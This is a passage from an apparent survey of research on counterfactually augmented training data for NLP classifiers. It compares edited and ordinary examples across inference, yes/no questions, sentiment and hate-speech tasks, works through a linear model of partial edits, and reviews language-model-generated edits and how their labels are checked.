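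Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the matched comparison for sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, with 20 training runs in each round. They tested the models on MultiNLI, whose texts come from ten sources.

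Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but using them in place of ordinary pairs did not. Median accuracy on MultiNLI was no higher with the combined set of originals and edits than with 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the combined set had too little variety. An edited pair repeats most of the words of its original, and the combined set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary sample and 21,500 in the originals alone. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) gives this some support. Howard, Singer and colleagues had a language model make looser edits to reviews, and in some settings these were better training data than the workers' minimal edits.

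RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the mixed set than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in a set of MultiNLI pairs, which changes no label but confuses a model that associates negation with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the workers' edits had strengthened this association. That is consistent with the word lists from the original experiment, where "no" was among the words that workers most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

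### The price of an edit

If an edit costs less than a new example, a fair comparison allows more edits. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages. Their workers changed up to four words of the question to reverse the answer and left the passage alone. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" became a question about season 3. They produced a dataset of 17,000 questions from about 4,000 originals.

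If a new question costs 1 and an edited one costs *r*, a set of *c* questions, one new and the rest edited, costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. A budget of 1,500 then buys 375 sets of four (1,500 questions) when *r* = 1, and 750 sets (3,000 questions) when *r* = 1/3.

Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the questions each budget would buy. They tested it on Gardner and colleagues' expert-edited BoolQ questions and on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, another reading comprehension dataset. At equal prices, training on edited questions worked about as well as training on unrelated ones. Training on edited questions worked better when an edit cost 60% of the price of a new question or less. At one third of the price, the advantage was about 10% on the expert-edited questions and 5% on MultiRC. An edited question was thus worth roughly as much for training as a new one, and the advantage came from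 buying more of them. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' result, although the two papers draw opposite conclusions about whether editing is worthwhile.

The same paper compares models trained on the full datasets. RoBERTa trained on the original BoolQ scored 68.7% on the crowd workers' edits and 71.1% on the experts' edits. Training on the workers' sets instead raised accuracy on their edits to 78.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on the experts' edits, to 69.3%. Some of the ten-point gain may reflect how the workers made their edits, since they kept changing a question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the right answer. Training on both datasets raised accuracy on the experts' edits to 76.4%, but used far more data.

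The case for editing therefore depends on *r*. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per question and estimated that writing a new one would typically cost $0.60. They note that the calculation does not apply where a dataset can use existing questions.

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed professional annotators who wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. Some started from empty boxes, and others from boxes containing the premise or a similar sentence, which they could edit. Both methods took three to four minutes per premise, or 60 to 80 seconds per example, so *r* was about 1. The comparison isn't exact, because these annotators were turning a sentence into a hypothesis, not changing the label of a finished example. But the Mechanical Turk workers needed four minutes for each edited sentence,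 so neither result suggests that label-changing edits are quick for this task.

Editing reduced the spurious clues in the hypotheses. The blind score was 57.9% for hypotheses written from scratch and 40.4% for edited copies of the premise. But reducing these clues did not improve performance on other tasks. When Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks, its average score was 72.2 with the hypotheses written from scratch and 69.6 with the edited ones. Without any inference data, it was 67.3.

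### Sexism and hate speech

Edited data looked better in a study of social media posts that also held the number of examples constant. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced part of the training data with edited copies for three tasks: sentiment, sexism and hate speech. One edit changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", which is not sexist. Edited copies made up half of the training examples for sentiment and hate speech, but a quarter for sexism, because the only available edits turned sexist examples into non-sexist ones.

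The scores below are macro F₁, an average over the two labels that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The new sources are other collections of posts.

| Task | Model | Same source, ordinary → with edits | New source, ordinary → with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Sentiment | Logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| Sexism | BERT | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
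| Sexism | Logistic regression | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

With edits, every model did worse on its own source and better on the new one, as expected if the edits removed spurious features that work only in the original collection. The weights of the logistic regression, another linear classifier, are consistent with this. Without edits, its most important words included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism, and with edits more of them were emotional or gendered words. But when edited examples replaced more than about half of the training data, the linear models' scores on new sources began to fall.

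Gendered words can mislead a classifier, since most posts that mention women are not sexist. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested similar models on posts that all contain such words. Training on edited data reduced the share of sexist posts that BERT missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless posts that it flagged from 16% to 37%. Average accuracy over the two classes therefore rose only from 60% to 65%.

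On a second test, made of short constructed examples about women, the share of sexist examples the model missed fell from 57% to 41%, but the share of non-sexist examples it wrongly flagged rose from 32% to 49%. Average accuracy over the two classes stayed at about 55%, while macro F₁ rose from 0.49 to 0.53. On this test, the model had become more likely to call an example sexist but no better at distinguishing sexist examples from non-sexist ones. Some of the large gain on sexism in the 2021 study may also come from the model calling more posts sexist.

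The evidence is stronger for hate speech. On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 constructed examples, training with edits cut BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8% and its missed cases from 35% to 13%. The model trained without edits wrongly flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits changed an emotional word, which probably taught BERT to handle such sentences.

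### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about the baseline. Edits helped whenever researchers added them to a small set of originals, including in the experiment of Huang and colleagues. The results diverge when the alternative is an equal number of ordinary examples:

| Training source and new source | Strongest model | Effect of edits at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, tested on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter | BERT | Gain of 4 to 5 points |
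| Posts, tested on other posts about sexism or hate speech | BERT | Gain of 0.10 or 0.03 in macro F₁ |
| BoolQ, tested on MultiRC | RoBERTa | About equal |
| SNLI, tested on MultiNLI | RoBERTa | No gain |

The choice of new source probably matters most. Genre words that predict a verdict on a film don't help judge kitchen appliances, so a classifier that has stopped using them has an advantage on Amazon reviews. MultiNLI, by contrast, shares many of SNLI's spurious features because its makers collected hypotheses in much the same way. In a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues examined, 407 of the 461 occurrences of "no" in hypotheses were in contradictions. A model that has learned to ignore "no" therefore loses a clue that still works there. Kaushik and colleagues make the same point with a classifier trained on book reviews and applied to audiobook reviews, where the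 associations with genre still hold.

Shared clues cannot explain the result of the negation test. The association between negation and contradiction was useless there, yet training on the edited data still hurt performance, probably because the edits had introduced a new clue.

The tasks differ too. A review's sentiment depends largely on opinion words, many of which are used for both films and appliances. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on numbers, places, actions or general knowledge, and 1,666 original pairs cover few of the possibilities. The variety that Huang and colleagues measured is therefore likely to matter more for sentence pairs.

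Stronger models may also have less to gain. In the 2021 study by Sen and colleagues, edits raised the linear model's score on new sentiment data by 0.16 and BERT's by only 0.02, but on sexism BERT gained more than the linear model. Both experiments without a gain used RoBERTa. None of these studies varied the model, the task and the test source separately, so it is uncertain how much each explanation matters.

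Work with a newer model suggests less room for improvement now, at least on text from the same source as the training data. In *Macro* (2026), fine-tuning Gemma3-12B on ordinary examples from two multilingual classification datasets produced most of the available gain. Only one of three sets of machine-written edits then raised accuracy on both datasets.

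## Training on one type of edit and testing on others

An edit can reverse a label in many ways, and the experiments above mostly pooled the workers' edits regardless of type. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the workers' edits to SNLI and BoolQ by type, trained models on one type at a time and tested them on the others.

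In their example, a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis that the two children near the lady are eating something. A worker could turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". Suppose that every worker changes the verb. Then "two" and every other unchanged word appear once with each label. A simple word-counting classifier trained on these pairs would give weight only to the verbs. These pairs would not teach it that the number matters, and it would accept a hypothesis about three children. Ordinary training data might have taught it to compare the numbers.

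The mechanism that stops a model from using spurious features can also stop it from using real evidence that workers leave unchanged when they edit the inputs.

### A linear model of partial edits

Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The evidence **x**ᵣ and the spurious features **x**ₛ are lists of numbers that each follow the label, with independent noise of variance 1:

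**x**ᵣ = *y***μ**ᵣ + noise  **x**ₛ = *y***μ**ₛ + noise

The longer the vector **μ**ᵣ or **μ**ₛ, the better those features predict the label. Let both have length 1. The model predicts *y* with **w**·**x**, and least-squares regression on unlimited data gives it the weights

**w** = (*I* + **μμ**ᵀ)⁻¹**μ** = **μ** / (1 + ‖**μ**‖²)

where **μ** is **μ**ᵣ and **μ**ₛ joined together. The weights then depend on the training data as follows:

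- **No edits.** ‖**μ**‖² is 2, so the weights are **μ**ᵣ/3 on the evidence and **μ**ₛ/3 on the spurious features.
- **Full edits.** To reverse a label, the worker shifts all the evidence by −2*y***μ**ᵣ, to where it would normally be for the opposite label. The spurious features stay where they were, so they agree with the label in the originals and disagree with it in the edited copies. Over the whole dataset, their correlations with the label and with the evidence are zero. The weights are **μ**ᵣ/2 on the evidence and zero on the spurious features, exactly as if the model had never seen the latter. This is the *robust predictor*.
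- **Partial edits.** The worker shifts only some of the evidence, **x**₁, and leaves the rest, **x**₂, alone. The correlation of **x**₂ with the label now cancels out too, so **x**₂ gets a weight of zero. The weight on **x**₁ is **μ**₁/(1 + *a*), where *a* = ‖**μ**₁‖² is the share of the evidence that the worker edits, between 0 and 1.

Joshi and He then compare each model with the robust predictor on test data in which the spurious features are pure noise. The error is the average squared difference between the two outputs. If **d** is the difference between the two sets of weights, and **d**ᵣ is the part of it that applies to the evidence, the error is ‖**d**‖² + (**d**ᵣ·**μ**ᵣ)². Without edits, **d**ᵣ is **μ**ᵣ/6 and the spurious part has length 1/3, so the error is 1/36 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 1/6. With partial edits, it is

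*a*(1 − *a*)²/4(1 + *a*)² + (1 − *a*)/4 + (1 − *a*)²/4(1 + *a*)² = (1 − *a*) / 2(1 + *a*)

This is greater than 1/6 when *a* is below 1/2, so partial edits are worse than no edits if they miss more than half of the evidence.

The paper gives a different threshold, (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. The discrepancy comes from one step in the appendix, where Joshi and He set the covariance between the edited and the unedited evidence to zero. Both follow the label in the test data, so the covariance is actually **μ**₂**μ**₁ᵀ. Without this term, the error comes out as 1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *a*, which is too high for every *a* strictly between 0 and 1:

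| Share of evidence edited, *a* | Error with partial edits | Error by the paper's formula | Error with no edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The paper's main point still holds. Partial edits can do more harm than good, but only if they miss half of the evidence rather than a quarter.

The threshold also depends on how strong the spurious features are. If ‖**μ**ₛ‖² is *s* instead of 1, the same calculation gives an error of *s*/(2(2 + *s*)) without edits, and partial edits are worse than none when the unedited share, 1 − *a*, is above *s*/(1 + *s*). With weak spurious features (*s* = 0.25), partial edits do harm if they miss more than a fifth of the evidence. With strong ones (*s* = 4), they can miss up to four fifths and still help. This assumes that the spurious features don't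 predict the label in the new data. If they do, editing looks worse.

### Six types of edit

Real text does not come divided into **x**₁ and **x**₂, so Joshi and He used the form of the edit as a stand-in for the kind of evidence it changes. They sorted the edits with linguistic rules and, where an edit fitted several types, used a fixed order of priority. The counts include both originals and edited copies:

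| Edit type | Example | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | adding "not" to "A dog is fetching" | 200 | 683 |
| Number ("quantifier") | "many children" → "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Word swap ("lexical") | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | "man" → "tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | "lazy person" → "person" | 562 | 44 |
| Phrase swap ("resemantic") | "saw" → "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |

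Negations and numbers together make up only 8% of the SNLI examples. Workers who are free to choose an edit seldom choose these, although both often determine whether one sentence follows from another.

For SNLI, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on each of the three largest types, using 700 originals and their 700 edited copies. The baseline was a model trained on a similar number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The test sets contain originals and edited copies of a single type, so a model that gave both versions the same answer could score at most 50%. The scores are averages over five random seeds, and bold marks the type that the model trained on:

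| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | **79.7%** | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | **79.3%** | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | **75.3%** | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by four points and lowered it on negations by 14. The negation test has only 80 examples, so a 14-point drop is about 11 examples, but the same model also did worse on word swaps, phrase swaps and numbers. The model trained on word swaps did worse than the baseline on all five other types of edit.

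Some of the training did transfer to other types of edit. The model trained on insertions did better than the baseline on deletions, as expected, since a deletion pair is an insertion pair in reverse. Training on phrase swaps improved accuracy on word swaps, insertions and deletions. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the type, since a phrase swap can replace any part of a sentence and so the type includes many changes that resemble the others. In the linear model, a broad type edits a larger share of the evidence. Training on phrase swaps did not help with numbers or negations, though, and the model trained on them did slightly worse than the baseline even on phrase swaps.

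### How much depends on the baseline

The baseline in that table used one sample of ordinary pairs, and it seems to have been a lucky one. In the appendix, Joshi and He give a second set of scores for the edit-trained models, along with a baseline averaged over five different samples. This changes the picture considerably. Averaging each model's accuracy over the five types that it did not train on gives:

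| Trained on | First scores: edits vs ordinary pairs | Appendix: edits vs ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 67.5% vs 72.2% | 71.4% vs 68.9% |
| Insertions | 65.9% vs 72.3% | 67.5% vs 69.7% |
| Phrase swaps | 72.3% vs 71.9% | 72.4% vs 69.2% |

In the appendix, the models trained on word swaps and phrase swaps beat the baseline on every untrained type. Only training on insertions still lowers scores, with negation at 57.8% against the baseline's 66.8%. It is therefore uncertain whether training on one type usually makes a model worse at the others. In both sets of scores, models trained on word swaps or insertions gain most, or nearly most, on their own type, and training on a narrow type can make a model worse at other types.

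Mixing the edits into a larger ordinary dataset removes most of the damage. When Joshi and He trained models on 7,000 examples, 10% of them edited copies of one type, no model fell more than 1.5 points below the baseline on any type. The model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negations, the same as the baseline. The gains on the trained type also shrank, to 3.6 points for word swaps, 0.9 for insertions and 1.2 for phrase swaps.

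### Yes/no questions

Edits to BoolQ questions transferred better. RoBERTa could not beat random guessing when it trained on edited questions alone, so Joshi and He kept the 9,427 examples of the BoolQ training set and replaced some of them with edited data, 683 examples of one type at a time:

| Training data | Word swap | Negation | Phrase swap | Number | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 65.8% | 62.6% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 57.1% |
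| With word swaps | **77.4%** | 64.3% | 80.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| With negations | 63.2% | **72.9%** | 66.7% | 61.8% | 65.4% |
| With phrase swaps | 72.3% | 64.9% | **75.6%** | 70.0% | 64.9% |

Ten of the 12 scores on untrained types are above the baseline. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on numbers by almost ten points, and it raised accuracy on phrase swaps more than training on phrase swaps did. Changing one number for another is much like changing one word for another, so the types are not entirely distinct. Training carried over less between negation and the two kinds of swap. Training on negation raised accuracy on negations by ten points but slightly lowered it on word swaps and phrase swaps, and training on either kind of swap raised accuracy on negations by only about two points.

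The gains may also be wide because the BoolQ workers edited against a RoBERTa model. All their edits may share features that made them hard for that model, and training on any type of edit could help with those features. If so, some of the gains come from learning the habits of one group of workers and would not carry over to edits made in another way. This fits the earlier comparison on BoolQ, where training on the workers' questions did not help with the experts' edits.

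### More types, more data and stronger models

If each type of edit teaches a model about one part of the evidence, a wider range of types should help on new sources. Joshi and He trained on insertions alone, then added one type at a time while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the number of types grew. This supports the theory, but training on insertions had generalized worst to most other types, so part of the rise may come from using fewer insertions.

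Collecting more edits of the same kind is less useful. With fewer than about 2,000 training examples, models trained on the SNLI edits did better on MultiNLI than models trained on equally many ordinary pairs. With more examples, the ordinary pairs were better, which agrees with the matched-budget result for 8,300 pairs. Each new ordinary example can bring a new kind of evidence, whereas workers tend to repeat the edits they have already made. Joshi and He also trained models on BoolQ and tested them on MultiRC. Edited questions were about as good as ordinary ones at around 1,000 examples, but performance got worse as they added more edited questions. They suspect that the models were overfitting to a few types of edit.

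The benefit also depended on the model. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on the SNLI edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had seen more text in pretraining, scored 70.1% with the edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model needs the edits less because it can already learn from the few ordinary examples in which a number or a negation decides the answer, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

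### Edits that create spurious features

Joshi and He also checked whether the SNLI edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, as Huang and colleagues suspected. Among the original hypotheses with a negation word, the share labelled as contradictions was already high, and adding the edited copies raised it further. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, models trained on the edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. On the negation test that Huang and colleagues had used, the scores were 49.6% and 57.5%. These differences are larger than most in the transfer experiments.

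The edits also strengthened word overlap as a clue to entailment. In SNLI, a hypothesis that shares nearly all its words with the premise is usually entailed. Workers who made a small edit to produce an entailment often created such a pair, and entailments made up a larger share of the pairs with more than 90% overlap in the edited data. There is no evidence that the stronger clue made the models worse. However, on HANS, a set of challenge examples built around this clue, both kinds of model scored below 10% on the pairs without entailment, so the test could hardly have detected a further decline.

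Editing can also make a model rely too much on real evidence. In the linear model, the robust predictor gives the edited evidence a weight of **μ**₁/2, but partial edits raise this to **μ**₁/(1 + *a*), or two thirds of **μ**₁ when *a* is 1/2. The increase makes up for the unedited evidence that the model ignores. Something similar happens with social media posts. In 2021, Sen and colleagues found that 79% of the edits to sexist posts changed a gendered word, but only 23% of the edits to posts in the hate speech dataset changed a term for a group. They trained BERT on direct edits like these, on indirect edits such as added negations, or on an equal mix, with edits making up 10% to 20% of the training data. On posts from a new source, direct edits worked best for sexism and the mix worked best for hate speech.

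In their 2022 study, Sen and colleagues ran the three kinds of model on HateCheck, and the model trained on direct edits raised the most false alarms for both tasks. If an edit makes a post harmless just by removing the word "females", a model may learn that any post with this word is sexist. For hate speech, training on the mix of edits reduced false alarms without lowering macro F₁.

### Five types of edit to statements about tables

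The closest later test of transfer uses statements about tables from Wikipedia-style infoboxes, with the same three labels as SNLI. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) further trained a RoBERTa model that had already learned the task, using 500 edited statements of one type. Negations and changes to numbers (a comic that has run for over 5 years becomes one that has run for over 10) or places (a publisher's Asian branch becomes its British one) often change the label. Misspellings and paraphrases leave the label unchanged.

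| Further training | Misspelling | Negation | Number | Place | Paraphrase | Original statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 72.7% |
| Misspellings | **59.2%** | 43.7% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| Negations | 52.8% | **71.9%** | 69.6% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 66.9% |
| Numbers | 47.3% | 49.6% | **85.4%** | 83.0% | 57.6% | 62.1% |
| Places | 47.4% | 53.9% | 84.6% | **86.1%** | 53.5% | 55.8% |
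| Paraphrases | 58.3% | 40.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% | **66.8%** | 73.6% |

Training on edited numbers improved accuracy on edited places almost as much as training on places did, and the reverse was also true. Both require the model to compare one detail of the statement with one cell of the table, so this could be a real shared skill. But both kinds of training also lowered accuracy on the original statements, by 11 and 17 points. If swapping a number or a place usually produces a contradiction, a model could get these results by answering "contradiction" more often. The test sets contain only the edited statements, without their originals, so they would not reveal this. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), an earlier study with the same tables, likewise found that further training on edited statements or edited tables raised accuracy on those edits and lowered it on the original test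 sets.

Negation again differed from the other types of edit. Training on it added 25 points on negations and no more than 2.4 on any other type. Training on the two answer-preserving types made the model worse at negations, by 3 and 6 points, which resembles the trade-off Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

Training on a mix of all five types, with 100 statements of each, raised average accuracy over the five tests by 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the best single type. Accuracy on the original statements fell by only 2.3 points. Training on the types one after another was less reliable because the model partly forgot the earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues also tested the model on about 100 examples of a sixth type, swapped words, and report that more training on the mix made the model more robust to it.

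They also tested GPT-3.5 on single types of edit, but by prompting it instead of training it. Each prompt described one type and gave worked examples with their reasoning. Compared with a prompt without examples, all five prompts raised accuracy on misspellings, negations and paraphrases, but only the misspelling prompt raised it on numbers and places. The gains are weak evidence of transfer, because worked examples of unedited statements produced similar gains. Those examples gave an average accuracy of 64.2% on the edited statements, and only the misspelling prompt did better (67.1%). With the prompt about places, GPT-3.5 scored 59.3% on places, slightly below the 61.0% it reached without examples.

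### Large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Joshi and He's experiment on a large language model by fine-tuning it on one type of label-changing edit and testing it on the others. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B only on a mix of all five types, and both models improved. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on changes to characters, words or sentences, but each was tested only on unaltered inputs and changes at its own level. Other recent work tests models on data from a new source. Singh, in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, added 703 machine-written pairs of valid and fallacious arguments to the training data of DeBERTa, a model of similar size to RoBERTa. False alarms on 300 samples from Reddit fell from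 64% to 26.7%, but this does not show whether the model became sensitive to kinds of fallacy missing from the pairs.

Two studies come close to this question, but they describe a situation and ask what would have happened if one thing had been different, rather than editing the input. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 mini, a small language model, on pairs of questions about what happened and what would have happened. One puzzle is about party guests who are happy if they get enough candy, or if certain other guests are happy. They then tested the model on related causes and effects in three more realistic problems, about cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school mathematics.

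The model's error rate fell to about half its original level on the relationships it had trained on. After training on how A affects B and how B affects C, it also made 31% to 42% fewer errors about how A affects C. But after training on one effect of a cause, it made 17% to 104% more errors about other effects of that cause than before any training, depending on the training method. Training on a different cause of the same effect reduced errors by 34% to 47%. Hüyük and colleagues point out that the question about what actually happened stays the same in this case, so some of the gain may be recall.

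How a model is trained may matter as much as the range of examples it trains on. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters a short program containing a hidden number, along with the program's output for one input. The models had to work out what the hidden number could be, and then what the output would have been for another input. All the training programs used simple if-else conditions. The tests included longer conditions, loops, several hidden numbers and word problems in English.

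When the models learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, they improved by about 40% on new if-else programs but became less accurate on the unfamiliar tasks. With reinforcement learning, in which they wrote their own solutions and received a reward for correct answers, their accuracy on the unfamiliar programs rose to between 1.5 and 2 times its original level, and they also improved on the word problems. Joshi and He's models, like nearly all the others trained on edited text so far, learned from labelled examples. No one has yet tested whether rewards would make sensitivity to one type of edit carry over to another.

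## Edits written by language models, and losses that use the pair

People who edit text tend to make the same few kinds of change, and a model trained on their edits can learn to ignore whatever they didn't change. Researchers have tried to fix this by having language models write more varied edits, and by changing the loss to treat an original and its edited copy as a pair instead of as two unrelated examples.

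### Borrowing words from other reviews

Wu and colleagues built an early generator, Polyjuice, in 2021 by fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user picks the type of edit with a code such as "negation" or "insert". *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types, including all six that Joshi and He tested. Polyjuice does not aim for a particular label, though, so people still have to label its output, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out.

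Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, wanted variety without a fixed list of types, so they took the words for each edit from text that other people had written. Their system has three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** For each review, a search model looks through about 8 million sentences from other reviews for one with the opposite verdict. A complaint about a "just plain boring sequel" brings up "The most delightful trailer ever". The search model learned from the 1,700 reviews that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's workers had edited. Training pulled each original towards its edited copy and pushed it away from its own paraphrases.
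2. **Editing.** A program reduces the retrieved sentences to a list of keywords. GPT-3 then edits the original review using words from the list, with the instructions that the crowd workers had received and four worked examples.
3. **Training.** The researchers added 1,700 edited reviews to the full IMDb training set, and 9,500 edited pairs to MultiNLI. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on each combined set.

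The table gives accuracy after training on IMDb plus 1,700 additional reviews of various kinds:

| Added to IMDb | Tweets | Film-review sentences | Yelp | Workers' edits | Experts' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| Amazon film reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| Crowd workers' edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-3 edits, no retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 86.2% | 83.4% |
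| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 86.4% | 84.6% |

CORE raised accuracy on the three new sources by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the workers' edits. GPT-3's edits raised it by 2.2 points without any retrieved words, so retrieval accounts for less than half of CORE's gain. The Amazon reviews are a poor control for the effect of adding the same amount of ordinary data. Accuracy fell by 11 points when they added only 7% more data, which suggests that something was wrong with them, perhaps their labels.

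Retrieval mattered more for natural language inference. On HANS, the challenge set built around word overlap, accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with edits GPT-3 made without retrieval, and 72.6% with CORE's edits. Without retrieval, GPT-3 also made more easy edits, with 15% negations and 23% word swaps, compared with 7% and 12% for CORE. On most other inference tests, CORE's edits changed accuracy by less than two points.

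The human-edited reviews come from different editors than CORE's training edits, but Dixit and colleagues did not sort the reviews by type of edit. The gains on these reviews could come entirely from types of edit that also appear in the training set.

### Whether the correct answer changed

A generated edit is only useful as training data if its label is right. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of CORE's edits by hand and found that the labels were wrong for 41% of the reviews and 40% of the inference examples. Random guessing between two labels would be wrong 50% of the time. The edits can therefore have taught the model little about which words change the correct label, and much of the improvement on new sources may have come from training on more varied text.

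One fix is to have another model check the labels. In *DISCO* (2022), GPT-3 writes the edits for inference pairs and a classifier trained for the task filters them. The baseline was built on WANLI, a dataset that people and GPT-3 made together. The filtered edits raised its accuracy by more than 30% on two edited test sets, one of them written by people, but only marginally on an edited version of WANLI. Again, the test edits had different authors from the training edits but may have been of the same types.

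The model that checks the edits may itself be unreliable. In *Truth or Twist*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models edit news items, film-review sentences and inference pairs, and compared the verdicts of 15 judge models with those of 90 people. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of edits that had changed the label was off by 22.78 percentage points on average.

The model judges erred in both directions. When Llama3-70B edited film-review sentences, people thought that 42% of the labels had changed, while the same model, used as a judge, gave a figure of about 86%. On inference pairs, people saw a change in every case, but the judges missed many. (These comparisons reverse the paper's stated sign for the differences between people and judges, because its definition would give some judges a rate above 100%.) Classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset were often the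 worst judges, although they were among the best at labelling ordinary examples. They may have learned spurious features that the edits left unchanged.

The human verdicts are also imprecise, because each figure rests on only 45 edits and agreement between annotators was moderate. The measure counts any change of label as a success, so an inference edit meant to produce a contradiction passes even if it produces a neutral pair.

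Some systems accept an edit as soon as a classifier changes its prediction, without checking whether the correct answer has changed. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model revise each edit until a BERT classifier gave the target label, and tested six kinds of feedback. Training on these edits raised accuracy on human-edited reviews from 50% to between 71% and 91%, depending on the feedback. On human-edited SNLI premises, accuracy fell with all six, from 33% to between 27% and 33%, while training on human edits raised it to 51%. An edit that changes a classifier's prediction from "positive" to "negative" usually does change the verdict of a review, but in inference a changed prediction is a less reliable sign that the correct answer has changed.

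Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, got a similar result in a study of six languages. Three language models edited premises from XNLI, a translated version of MultiNLI, and the researchers added the edits to the training data of a multilingual BERT. They labelled each edit with the prediction of the model that had written it. These are the results for English:

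| Author of the added edits | English training: ordinary test | English training: human edits | Six languages: ordinary test | Six languages: human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 38% | 72.2% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 26% | 73.5% | 36% |
| Gemma3-27B | 71.7% | 34% | 74.6% | 38% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 70.9% | 34% | 74.6% | 30% |

Accuracy rose on ordinary pairs in all six comparisons but fell on human-edited pairs in five of them. Xu and colleagues saw the same split after distillation. The evidence here is thin. Every score on the human edits is an even whole number, which suggests the test had only 50 pairs. If so, the largest drop was six pairs and the smallest was one. The baseline was also barely above the 33% expected from guessing. When the edits for the other five languages were translations of the English ones, English accuracy on the human edits rose by two points.

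On a second task, sorting sentences by topic, the generated edits raised accuracy on human-edited English sentences by 2 to 18 points in all six comparisons. The human edits came from different editors in both tasks, and the researchers did not group them by type.

### Aligning the gradient with the edit

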